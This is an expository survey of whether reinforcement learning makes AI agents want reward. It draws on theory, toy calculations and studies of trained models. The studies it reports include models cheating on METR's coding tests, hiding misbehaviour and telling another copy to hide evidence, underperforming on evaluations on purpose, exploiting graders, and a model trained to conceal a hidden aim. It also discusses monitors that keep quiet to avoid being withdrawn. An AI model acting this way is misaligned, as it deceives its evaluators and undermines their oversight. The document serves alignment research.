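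A coauthor of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* replies that this is compatible with the paper's account, because a person can value the drug and also value not being a drug user, and infer both from their rewards. That is true, but it doesn't settle which rewards to discount. The person could just as well discount their shame, on the grounds that they would feel it whenever their friends disapproved.

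Refusing a drug in advance doesn't show whether people treat their rewards as evidence. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* explains the refusal by saying that people plan with learned predictions of how good things are, and these predictions can rate a drug as bad even if taking it would bring a large reward. Some people go further and take medicines that make alcohol or opioids less rewarding. The evidential view predicts the same behaviour.

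The two explanations differ more over what happens after someone has taken the drug. People who understand a drug's chemistry still become addicted, though they should learn little from the rush if people discounted rewards whose cause they knew. So at least some of the brain's learning seems to ignore where a reward came from. De Font-Reaulx could reply that illusions often persist too, since two equal lines can still look unequal after we measure them. But someone who has measured the lines doesn't usually keep acting as if they were unequal.

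### Rats that suddenly want salt

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) describes an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge that tests how much animals learn about value from past rewards. Rats that had never lacked salt saw a stick come out of the wall, and eight seconds later got a spray of extremely salty water in the mouth. They learned to dread the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall. The experimenters then gave the rats injections that made them crave salt. The next time the stick appeared, without the spray, they ran over and gnawed it.

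Simple temporal-difference learning can't explain this. It predicts that the rats would avoid the stick, which had only ever led to something bad, until they had tasted salt while craving it. The evidential view has the same difficulty if reward signals are a rat's only evidence about value. The signals also change with the rat's needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that salt normally lowers the activity of rats' dopamine neurons, but after sodium depletion it produces larger peaks than sugar does.

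One commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* suggested that such rats always value a balanced body, and that salt serves this only when they are short of salt. One author agreed for cases where this is the simpler description of the rewards, and said that otherwise the rats' values have changed. Either way, the rats must already have something that connects the need for salt to its taste. Byrnes thinks it is an innate circuit that makes the expectation of salt attractive to an animal that lacks salt.

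Byrnes also discusses an experiment in which Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats don't apply such knowledge generally. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. If rats worked out the value of a drink from a general concern for their bodies, we would expect them to favour the lever without that experience.

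Byrnes suspects that delay explains much of the difference. The salt came as soon as the stick withdrew, while a rat that pressed the lever still had to walk to the food or drink and open a flap. In a related test, rats that had eaten their fill kept pressing a lever for food but rarely opened the flap to get it. This behavior looks more like the result of several mechanisms with different information than of one estimate of value. People can reason about their needs in ways that rats can't, so the experiments are weaker evidence about the diner and her larvae.

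### Evidence of what?

A camera can be wrong about whether a floor is clean because the floor's state doesn't depend on the camera's report. What could make a person's rewards wrong is harder to identify. Wentworth and Lorell compare individual rewards with the overall pattern of rewards, so a few can be misleading but most can't. If nearly all of someone's rewards came from a drug for many years, the simplest description of the pattern might be that they value the drug.

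Another commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* imagines a person who loses all reward signals and receives a device for programming new ones. The person would probably try to restore the old rewards from what they remember of their values, so the commenter concludes that values must consist of more than rewards. One of the authors replies that a company might restore a lost database from a temporary copy, even though the database is normally the authority. This explains why the person could carry on, but it also means that their values would guide them for a while without rewards to define those values.

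Pleasant feelings may not be evidence at all. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* describes a dispute over whether such a feeling means "this is good" or "more of this!" The second is a command, which can be unwise but not false. If reward signals are also commands, they can't be inaccurate.

De Font-Reaulx denies that basic value has to exist outside the mind. He imagines Kurt, who tries to be as holy as possible. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. Likewise, basic value is whatever quantity plays this role in Kurt's thinking: the more of it he expects, the more strongly it motivates him.

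This makes sense of Kurt's behaviour, but the condition for temporal-difference learning to succeed compares the signal with $u_{\theta^*}$, so it has no definite meaning until something determines what $\theta^*$ is. In the sugar example, de Font-Reaulx stipulates that it is healthy eating. We could also describe the same doughnut-eater as someone whose target is sweetness and whose signal is perfectly accurate. His reaction to the calorie count would help us decide between these descriptions, since the count should put him off only if he cares about his health. Even if it did put him off, Byrnes could say that the doughnut-eater just likes to think of himself as someone who eats well.

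## Does training with reward produce an agent that wants reward?

People receive rewards throughout their lives and can keep revising their view of what those rewards mean. A trained network usually stops receiving rewards when its training ends, so any aim it pursues afterwards must already be in the network. Turner's trash-collecting robot has only routines and no notion of reward. To judge whether real agents end up like this robot, we need to know what a reward does to a network.

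### What a reward changes

REINFORCE is one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. The network computes $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After the agent acts, the algorithm changes them by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

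The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The return $G_t$ and the step size $\alpha$ determine how far to move them.

Suppose the cleaning robot cleans 20% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Its policy is set by a single number $z$, with $\pi(\text{clean}) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If it cleans and earns a reward of 1, an update with a step size of 0.5 raises its probability of cleaning to about 27%. If it does nothing and earns 0, its policy stays the same.

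Training uses reward only to update the policy. The policy maps states to action probabilities, so it does not have to represent reward when the robot chooses an action. A reward that the robot never collects has no effect on the policy, however large it is. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of hanging a picture over the lens on each attempt, there is only about a 1% chance that it will do so, and collect the reward, in 10,000 attempts.

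However, averaged over many attempts, these updates move the weights in the direction that raises expected return fastest. A reply to Turner's essay similarly argues that developers typically use this training to find policies that get a lot of reward. Training therefore selects for getting reward, and the dispute is over whether it also selects for wanting reward.

### What Turner claims and denies

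Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* predicts that training neural networks with reinforcement learning won't produce agents that value reward for its own sake and above all else. It also claims that reward is a way to shape an agent's thinking, not a measure of how good outcomes are. The second claim could be true even if the prediction were false, because reward might shape an agent into wanting reward.

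Turner accepts that training with reward can produce an agent that wants reward. If someone thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" and then enjoys the pizza, the enjoyment strengthens that thought along with the others that led them to eat it. Turner expects generally intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, as many people seem to, but not as their main goal. A note from 2023 limits the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with an explicit model of the world.

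The main argument is that an agent can discover the button behind its rewards without wanting to press it. The trash-collecting robot may understand that pressing the button would make it press the button more often. But its training has strengthened thoughts about trash, not thoughts about reinforcement, so it has no reason to want this. If it wants trash put away, it has a reason to refuse, since it can foresee that pressing the button would make it stop caring about trash. Hibbard's person who turns down methamphetamine reasons the same way.

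Training selects agents for high reward, which is the usual reason given for thinking they will want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for reproductive success without making it their overriding aim. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects.

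This is a good answer to anyone who infers a desire for reward from selection alone. But it doesn't favour any of the three aims, so it gives no reason to expect the intended one either. The comparison with evolution is also weaker for language models. Our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not turn that concept into a motive. A language model, however, has been trained on text about tests, graders and rewards before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner notes that starting from such a model changes which thoughts training can strengthen, but does not analyse the effect.

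### Planners, general learners and exploration

Some agents do compute expected reward. AIXI does so by definition, and so does any program that predicts its rewards and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. Value iteration, a standard planning method, estimates the future reward from every state and repeatedly updates each estimate using those of neighbouring states. In Turner's example, if taking a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, this method will eventually send the agent there. Turner accepts this but doubts that real training resembles it, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon die.

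Most language models have no separate planner built around predicted reward. A network might learn to plan internally, but that would leave open whether it plans to get reward or something else.

A sufficiently general learner might learn to pursue reward as a strategy. In Cohen's example, an agent that plays unfamiliar video games has no routine for a new game and must work out what raises the score. Turner similarly allows that tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets could all strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task strengthens its own routines only in its own setting. But Turner adds that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

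Turner advises limiting exploration by keeping the reward button away from an agent until it can foresee what pressing the button would do, because an agent that never presses the button during training can't form a habit of pressing it. But if the agent already wants high readings and has had no chance to fake them, it will behave well, and training will leave that desire in place. The agent may later work out from a description what the button does, and it would then have a motive to press it.

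### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 how training can leave an agent's aim undetermined. Their agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character crosses a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. As Højmark and colleagues recount, the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping over the obstacles. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong aim.

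The table shows the reward that agents with three different aims would earn, assuming each is fully competent and the one that runs to the right never bumps into the coin by accident.

| Aim | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere, and the coin earns the reward | Coin elsewhere, and a faulty scorer rewards reaching the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Get the coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Get reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |

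Moving the coin in some training levels would penalise the agent that runs right, but it wouldn't separate the coin-seeker from the reward-seeker. Their rewards differ only when the scorer makes a mistake, and then the reward-seeker earns more. (It has to notice the mistake, which a simple game-playing network probably couldn't do.)

### Motives that training selects

In Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, motives compete for control of an AI's behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris define the influence of a "cognitive pattern" as how far it is "counterfactually responsible" for what the AI does (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). A pattern has a lot of influence if the AI would act very differently without it. Training raises the influence of some patterns and lowers that of others. A pattern is behaviourally fit if the actions it leads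 to help it keep its influence once developers deploy the AI.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw the causes and effects of this influence as a graph. Actions lead to reward, reward leads to reinforcement, and reinforcement leads to influence in deployment, which can in turn lead to things like long-term power. As Redwood Research summarises it, three main families of motive can be as fit as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
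- Schemers want something that influence in deployment would bring.
- "Kludges" are collections of narrower motives that together happen to produce the fittest behaviour.

A target-seeking agent is a kludge if it needs extra habits to collect rewards that it can't earn by pursuing its target. If the reward signal is perfectly accurate, the agent could lack these habits and still be as fit as a reward-seeker.

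Since the families can behave alike throughout training, the outcome depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning anything besides fitness that makes a motive more likely to develop. One such prior is simplicity. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies everywhere, so every task can strengthen it. But a schemer also needs a rule for when to stop pursuing reward in favor of something that better serves its long-term goal. Redwood Research suggests that if the model never uses this rule during training, the rule might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

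The simplicity of reward as a goal favours reward-seekers over schemers more clearly than over target-seekers, because "do what the user wants" is also a single goal that applies almost everywhere. A simple goal may also take a lot of work to pursue. A reward-seeker must work out how each task is scored, while a model that wants the user's program to work can often start writing it without that step.

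### How the fitness-seekers differ

The members of the fitness-seeking family earn similar scores in ordinary training but would make different choices elsewhere.

| What it wants | A choice that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Reward for the whole episode | Overwrites the reward that the training algorithm uses, even if its work fails the tests and the logged score is low |
| Return on its current action | With $\gamma = 0.5$, prefers a reward of 1 now to 1.5 one step later |
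| Influence in deployment | Gives up reward if that makes developers more likely to keep it |

An episode isn't always one conversation. Developers may reward a model separately for reviewing its own work and admitting that it cheated. Redwood Research counts the review as a different episode because it doesn't share a reward with the original work. During the review, a model that wants reward for its present episode has no reason to protect its earlier score, so it should admit to cheating if honest reviews score well.

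The same reasoning applies when developers use one copy of a model to monitor another. A monitor that wants only its own reward gains nothing by hiding the other copy's misbehaviour, and it risks a low score if developers find out. A monitor that wants influence in deployment may keep quiet because it expects developers to withdraw both copies if it reports the problem. Redwood Research expects this difference to shrink once models can disguise an attack so well that developers couldn't recognise it, because reporting would then earn no reward.

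Agents that want return on a single action may be safer still, because seizing control in one action would be nearly impossible. Redwood Research suggests that developers could create them with MONA, by giving each action its own approval term during training and setting that term to nearly zero in deployment. All the actions would then share the final reward, which would give the agent a reason to coordinate across them, even though at each action it would value only that action's return. But the essay expresses little confidence that such collusion would be difficult.

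Trying to remove reward-seekers could also make matters worse. A reward-seeker is fairly easy to notice because, for example, it grabs control of its reward when it gets the chance. If developers keep training against whatever they notice, they may produce an agent that wants influence in deployment and is patient enough to pass up the reward.

### Why a trait spreads

These arguments cover which motives training could favour but not by how much. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. A trait can be anything that varies between a model's answers, such as whether its reasoning mentions the grader.

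*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate paper, describes such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, for traits that belong to fixed answers, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$$

Here $z$ is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, $\bar z$ is the proportion of answers that have it, and $w$ is the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. If that factor rises in a straight line with the reward $R$, so that $w = 1 + \eta(R - \bar R)$, then

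$$\Delta \bar z = \eta \operatorname{Cov}(R, z) = \eta\,\bar z\,(1-\bar z)\,(\bar R_1 - \bar R_0)$$

where $\bar R_1$ and $\bar R_0$ are the average rewards of answers with and without the trait. Suppose 10% of a model's answers mention the grader and earn 0.6 on average, while the others earn 0.5. With $\eta = 1$, one update raises the proportion by $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.009$, from 10% to 10.9%. If none of the answers mention the grader, the change is zero however well such answers would have scored. This is Turner's point about exploration in another form.

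The equation doesn't require the trait to cause the higher reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports a simulation in which reward depended only on each action's hidden quality, and the experimenters gave the actions a trait correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. So if a model talks about graders more often as training proceeds, that is weak evidence that such talk earns reward, because the talk might just accompany longer or more careful reasoning.

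### More kinds of training

*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model, puts forward the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training consists of $T$ attempts spread evenly over $N$ environments. Each attempt strengthens one routine that is useful only in its own environment and one strategy that is useful in all of them. If a strategy's final influence is its starting weight times the number of attempts that strengthen it, a routine that starts with weight $w_L$ ends with $w_L T/N$, and a general strategy that starts with $w_G$ ends with $w_G T$. The general strategy ends up ahead if

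$$\frac{w_G}{w_L} > \frac{1}{N}$$

With 100 environments, reward-seeking can start out almost 100 times weaker than the routines and still dominate. The more detailed toy model in *Physics of RL* shows a similar pattern: reward-seeking that is initially less likely can still dominate if the training is varied enough. In both models, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line when the initial likelihood of reward-seeking and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales.

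Training for the largest language models is already very varied. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that it uses about a million environments and says that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computation than pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. The effective $N$ is probably much smaller, though, because ten thousand programming problems with the same kind of automatic test can all strengthen a single habit, such as handling the cases that tests usually include.

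The calculation also applies to any general strategy. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments without being a form of reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user wants is also useful in many environments. Varied training is therefore a good reason to expect general motives to replace narrow habits, but it doesn't show that the general motive will be a desire for reward.

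### What pretraining supplies

If several general motives earn the same reward, the one that is strongest at the start has an advantage. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours that a model learned in pretraining. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* includes "rich-get-richer" effects among the ways a model's starting point can shape the result.

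REINFORCE can produce this effect by itself. Suppose a model approaches 60% of its tasks wanting to help, 10% wanting a high score, and 30% carelessly. The first two motives always earn a reward of 1, and carelessness earns 0. Suppose the policy has one adjustable preference for each motive. If motive $i$ has probability $p_i$ and earns $R_i$, REINFORCE changes its preference by $\alpha\,p_i(R_i - \bar R)$ on average, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\bar R$ is the policy's average reward.

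| Motive | Before | Change in preference ($\alpha = 1$) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to help | 60% | 0.6 × 0.3 = +0.18 | 67.5% |
| Wanting a high score | 10% | 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.03 | 9.7% |
| Carelessness | 30% | 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21 | 22.8% |

The desire for a high score always gets the maximum reward, but it becomes slightly less common because the update strengthens the more common motive six times as much. So in this case, the growth factor $w$ in the Price equation depends on both a motive's reward and how common it is.

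This gives developers a chance to influence the outcome before reinforcement learning begins. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training constrains a model's motives even less than its actions, so developers might preserve good motives even in environments that reward bad behaviour. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, is more cautious about how well anyone can predict the results, but argues that a highly rewarded behaviour strengthens whatever motive produced it, at the expense of other motives the model might have acted on. If a model cheats because it thinks the user wants it to, training may therefore strengthen a different motive than if it cheats for the score.

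### When the grader is wrong

An early advantage for the desire to help may not last if helping earns less reward. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns more reward on average, training can favour agents that treat rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what the people who wrote them intended.

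For example, suppose an agent completes 60% of its missions if it follows the rules and 90% if it breaks them. A completed mission earns 1, and getting caught costs 2. If the monitor catches a fraction $d$ of violations, breaking the rules pays when

$$0.9 - 2d > 0.6, \quad\text{or}\quad d < 0.15$$

If a monitor catches 20% of violations, an agent earns more reward by following the rules than by breaking them. But if the agent gets better at hiding violations and the monitor catches only 10%, breaking the rules earns 0.7 and following them earns 0.6. Baum warns that further training can make an agent less safe in this way. Separate training in good behaviour may not solve the problem, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in only one of them.

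Better grading removes this advantage, but it doesn't penalise the desire for a high score. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that could write the expected test results into its code but decides not to because it thinks a grader would probably notice. The model behaves as its developers intended, but it is still seeking reward. With a perfect grader, a reward-seeker earns the same reward as an equally capable target-seeker that understands the target.

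The reward-seeker may do worse than the target-seeker if thinking about the grader takes time or causes errors. Suppose 2% of tasks contain a mistake the model can exploit for an extra 0.5 reward, which averages 0.01 per task. If thinking about the grader lowers reward by 0.02 on every task, the target-seeker gets more reward overall. A model can avoid most of this loss by looking for mistakes only where it has found them before, so if the mistakes are all of one kind, training may produce a habit of exploiting them and no wider interest in reward. Reward-seeking has the clearest advantage when mistakes are common and varied.

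Training environments do contain such mistakes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that in four games, each with a different kind of loophole, models often learned to exploit the loophole without being told to. Developers who find a loophole can close it or use inoculation prompting, which tells the model that exploiting it is allowed. Redwood Research notes that inoculation prompting can bring well-intentioned motives close to the maximum fitness, because a model that wants to follow instructions can then collect the reward too.

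Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, because tracking the grader increases reward under almost any reward function. Their measurements on an OpenAI model fit this expectation, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3. The two models differ in their pretraining, their training environments and probably the number of loopholes they encountered, any of which could explain the different results.

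## What do trained models do when they can see or reach their grader?

Researchers can't use arguments about training to determine what a particular model has learned to seek, so they also study trained models directly. One approach is to give a model access to its grader and observe what the model does.

### Models that grade themselves

The simplest way to give a model access to its grader is to let it grade its own work. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tried this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting trained them with REINFORCE for 500 rounds under three sets of rules.

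| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score |
| Honest | Yes | The true score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When Llama's own grade was its reward, its grades for summaries rose to nearly 1 while their true score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The gap between grade and true score was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. Control over the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the gap, and the rest is overconfidence that was present without it. Some of that overconfidence may come from the scoring method, which counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary and so can give a good summary a low score. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close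 to zero or negative otherwise.

An agent that maximises observed reward will choose manipulation if it earns the maximum reward and honest work earns less. Africa and Ting prove that this holds however much the agent discounts the future.

But the two models needn't have reasoned this way. In each round, REINFORCE strengthened the answer and its grade together, by an amount that depended on how far the grade was above a running average. If the average was 0.6 and the model gave itself 0.9, that answer and that grade both became more likely, whether the answer was good or bad. After enough rounds, this produces a habit of writing high grades, even if the model doesn't know that grades bring reward. A model that wanted reward should stop inflating its grades once it learned that some other number now determined its reward, whereas a model with only the habit would keep inflating them.

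Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the inflation as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned no extra reward in this condition, so it seems more likely that Mistral could already do single-digit sums and that training did not discourage correct answers.

### Cheating on tests of ability

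Larger models can find their own ways around a grader. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

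METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

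| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

To see why the figures differ so much, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, of which two succeed honestly, five cheat and three fail. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the evaluators discard the five attempts that cheated. For several of the longest tasks, discarding such attempts left METR with no data. METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement.

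These results show that the model will exploit a grader, but they don't show why. METR's test didn't update the model's weights, so a model that wanted only the reward used in training would have had no reason to cheat unless it thought it was being trained. A model that wanted to satisfy whatever grader it faced would cheat, and so would one that had picked up the habit of looking for tests from programming environments where doing so often worked.

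The model might also have thought that any route to a passing result was acceptable. This can't explain cases where it knew that the task forbade its strategy, but METR's definition also covers bugs that the instructions may not have mentioned. METR believes that prompts and exact task wording affect how often models cheat. Clearer instructions would reduce cheating caused by misunderstanding, but they might also reduce cheating by a reward-seeker, which could read "do not look at the tests" as a clue that the grader penalises looking.

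Concealment is harder to explain as a simple habit of passing tests, because it suggests that the model expects someone to object. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had some tendency to conceal misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. But a model might hide a violation to protect its score, to avoid being withdrawn, or because training had rewarded tidy reports.

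METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was so easy to see, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably also have caught something worse. If a later model cheated much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR's testing focused on the model's capabilities rather than its goals.

### A model with a known aim

Such evidence is easier to judge if we know what it looks like in a model whose aim we already know. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks built such a model. They trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, networks that predict how highly people would rate an answer and often serve as graders. They also trained it to hide this aim, then had four teams investigate it.

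In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for answers that recommend films, use unnecessary decimal places or encourage people to vote. They then generated several answers to each prompt, scored them by how many relevant biases each exploited, and trained the model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

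The second stage left out five of the biases, so the model had read about them but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. It still exploited them more often after this stage. A habit of recommending films doesn't explain why a model would start exploiting a different bias, so the model seems to have learned something more general, along the lines of "do what reward models rate highly". When Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers, the behaviour generalised less well.

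The model is therefore a fairly clear example of an approval-seeking agent, and its habits are unhelpful by any ordinary standard. It isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such agents, because its developers taught it about the biases and rewarded it for acting on them.

The study does show that a model's own account of itself may be very unreliable. Before the final stage of training, an automated interrogator could often get the model to admit what it was doing. When asked why it had written a probability in two formats, for instance, the model cited a bias in the reward models used in its training. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained it to prefer answers that concealed its aim. Afterwards it almost never disclosed that aim, even when the interrogator already had information about the biases or could write part of the model's reply for it.

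The original project had more success with indirect questions. Something about reward-model biases came out in 1.2% of samples when researchers had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when they had it complete a passage describing the assistant's strange behaviour from the outside. In the replication, both methods worked before the concealment training and essentially failed after it.

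Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the network with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into thousands of "features". One of the 20 most active features responded when the model recommended a film, added a needless decimal place or encouraged someone to vote. It also responded to the documents that described the biases, which suggests that a single internal mechanism connected these behaviours to those documents. But the researchers already knew the hidden aim when they found the feature, and in the original Llama it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. They are not sure that it would have led a team of auditors to the aim.

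### What models write about their graders

In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI published a study of what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario a model has been given. The word comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. A model can metagame without knowing whether it is being trained, tested or used normally, and it can be wrong about what the grader rewards.

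Researchers followed OpenAI's o3 model through a stage of reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. In tests for misbehaviour, the proportion of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training didn't include such tests. On engineering tests this proportion stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense increased there too. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test that gave the model a chance to falsify its logs, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also began to search its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

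In one test, o3 filled in a private survey about upgrades it might receive, and then had to give a copy to a safety board that would refuse the upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. While deciding whether to change its answers, o3 wrote "we only care about grade for this conversation", which reads like an admission that it was seeking reward. But as o3 reasoned about more possible sources of reward in this test, its rate of misbehaviour went up and down with no significant overall change. If o3 misbehaved because it wanted reward, it may have sometimes guessed that misbehaving would earn reward and sometimes that behaving well would.

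In another test, o3 read that scoring above a certain level would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. In a variant, it read that scoring *below* that level would prevent deployment. Over training, o3 reasoned more about being evaluated in the original version but not in the variant. So it brought the subject up more when it could gain by manipulating the result, as we would expect of an agent that treats evaluations as a means to something else. Simply becoming better at recognising tests would not explain the difference.

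Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects. In the test where o3 could benefit from a low score, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples and deliberate underperformance from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the test with the logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. These drops may mean that o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI was still working on ways to tell these explanations apart.

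Even when a model's reasoning is available, it often doesn't explain what the model does next. OpenAI could not work out from o3's written reasoning why it took misaligned actions in these tests. The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" somewhat interchangeably, along with odd terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", and the meaning of these words shifted over training. It could recognise that a test was about good behaviour and still conclude that passing meant following harmful instructions. A reward-seeker with that belief would follow them, so an action that looks like indifference to the grader may be a mistaken attempt to score well.

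There was also little sign that this reasoning had led to widespread cheating, since the rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed in training stayed very low throughout this period. In ordinary use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, wrote similar things early in its training. Its release report, the *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), gives several examples in which nobody had told the model it was being graded. In one, a user asked for a social media post with no hashtags in the main text, and the model listed what "the grader probably checks". The list largely repeated the user's requirements, so a target-seeking model could have used it too.

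A second example from the system card is harder to explain that way. The user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that, according to the computer's clock, had already passed. An assistant trying to help would ask what the user meant. The model instead speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date. Anthropic was concerned that such cases implied a model "prioritizing the appearance of task success over actual task success". Anthropic saw no clear instances of this in the finished model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its success than earlier models.

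Researchers found another case while checking 780 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. A version of Opus 4.8 without its usual refusals faced two conflicting requirements. It prioritized the one a grader could easily check, reasoning that the grader probably couldn't verify the other. The robot that cleans only where the camera can see makes the same choice, but a single transcript is little evidence of how often the model would.

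### Awareness that a model doesn't write down

A model's written reasoning may leave out most of its thoughts about its grader. Anthropic looked for these unwritten thoughts with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short text descriptions. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning and applied the tool at 50 random tokens (words or parts of words) in each. Another Claude model then judged whether any of the descriptions concerned a grader.

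In about 5% of episodes, the tool found that the model was aware of a grader, even though nothing in the prompt had suggested one and the model never mentioned it. In about 0.5%, the model appeared to adapt its behaviour to exploit the grader, but this figure includes episodes where the prompt mentioned grading.

The true rates could be much higher or lower. If a model thinks about its grader at 1% of the tokens in an episode, a sample of 50 tokens will miss this about 60% of the time. But if the tool wrongly describes one token in a thousand as about a grader, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 5% of episodes in which the model never thought about its grader. Anthropic had some evidence from other experiments that these descriptions weren't simply made up, but did not trust the tool to give precise rates.

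Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a single model, reported a more careful study. It used another version of the model, which differed from the final one in important ways. The researchers divided its coding environments by how easily a model could exploit the AI grader. Awareness of the grader was much more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost nowhere else. Grader awareness became more common during training, though noting that a grader existed increased more than trying to exploit it. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

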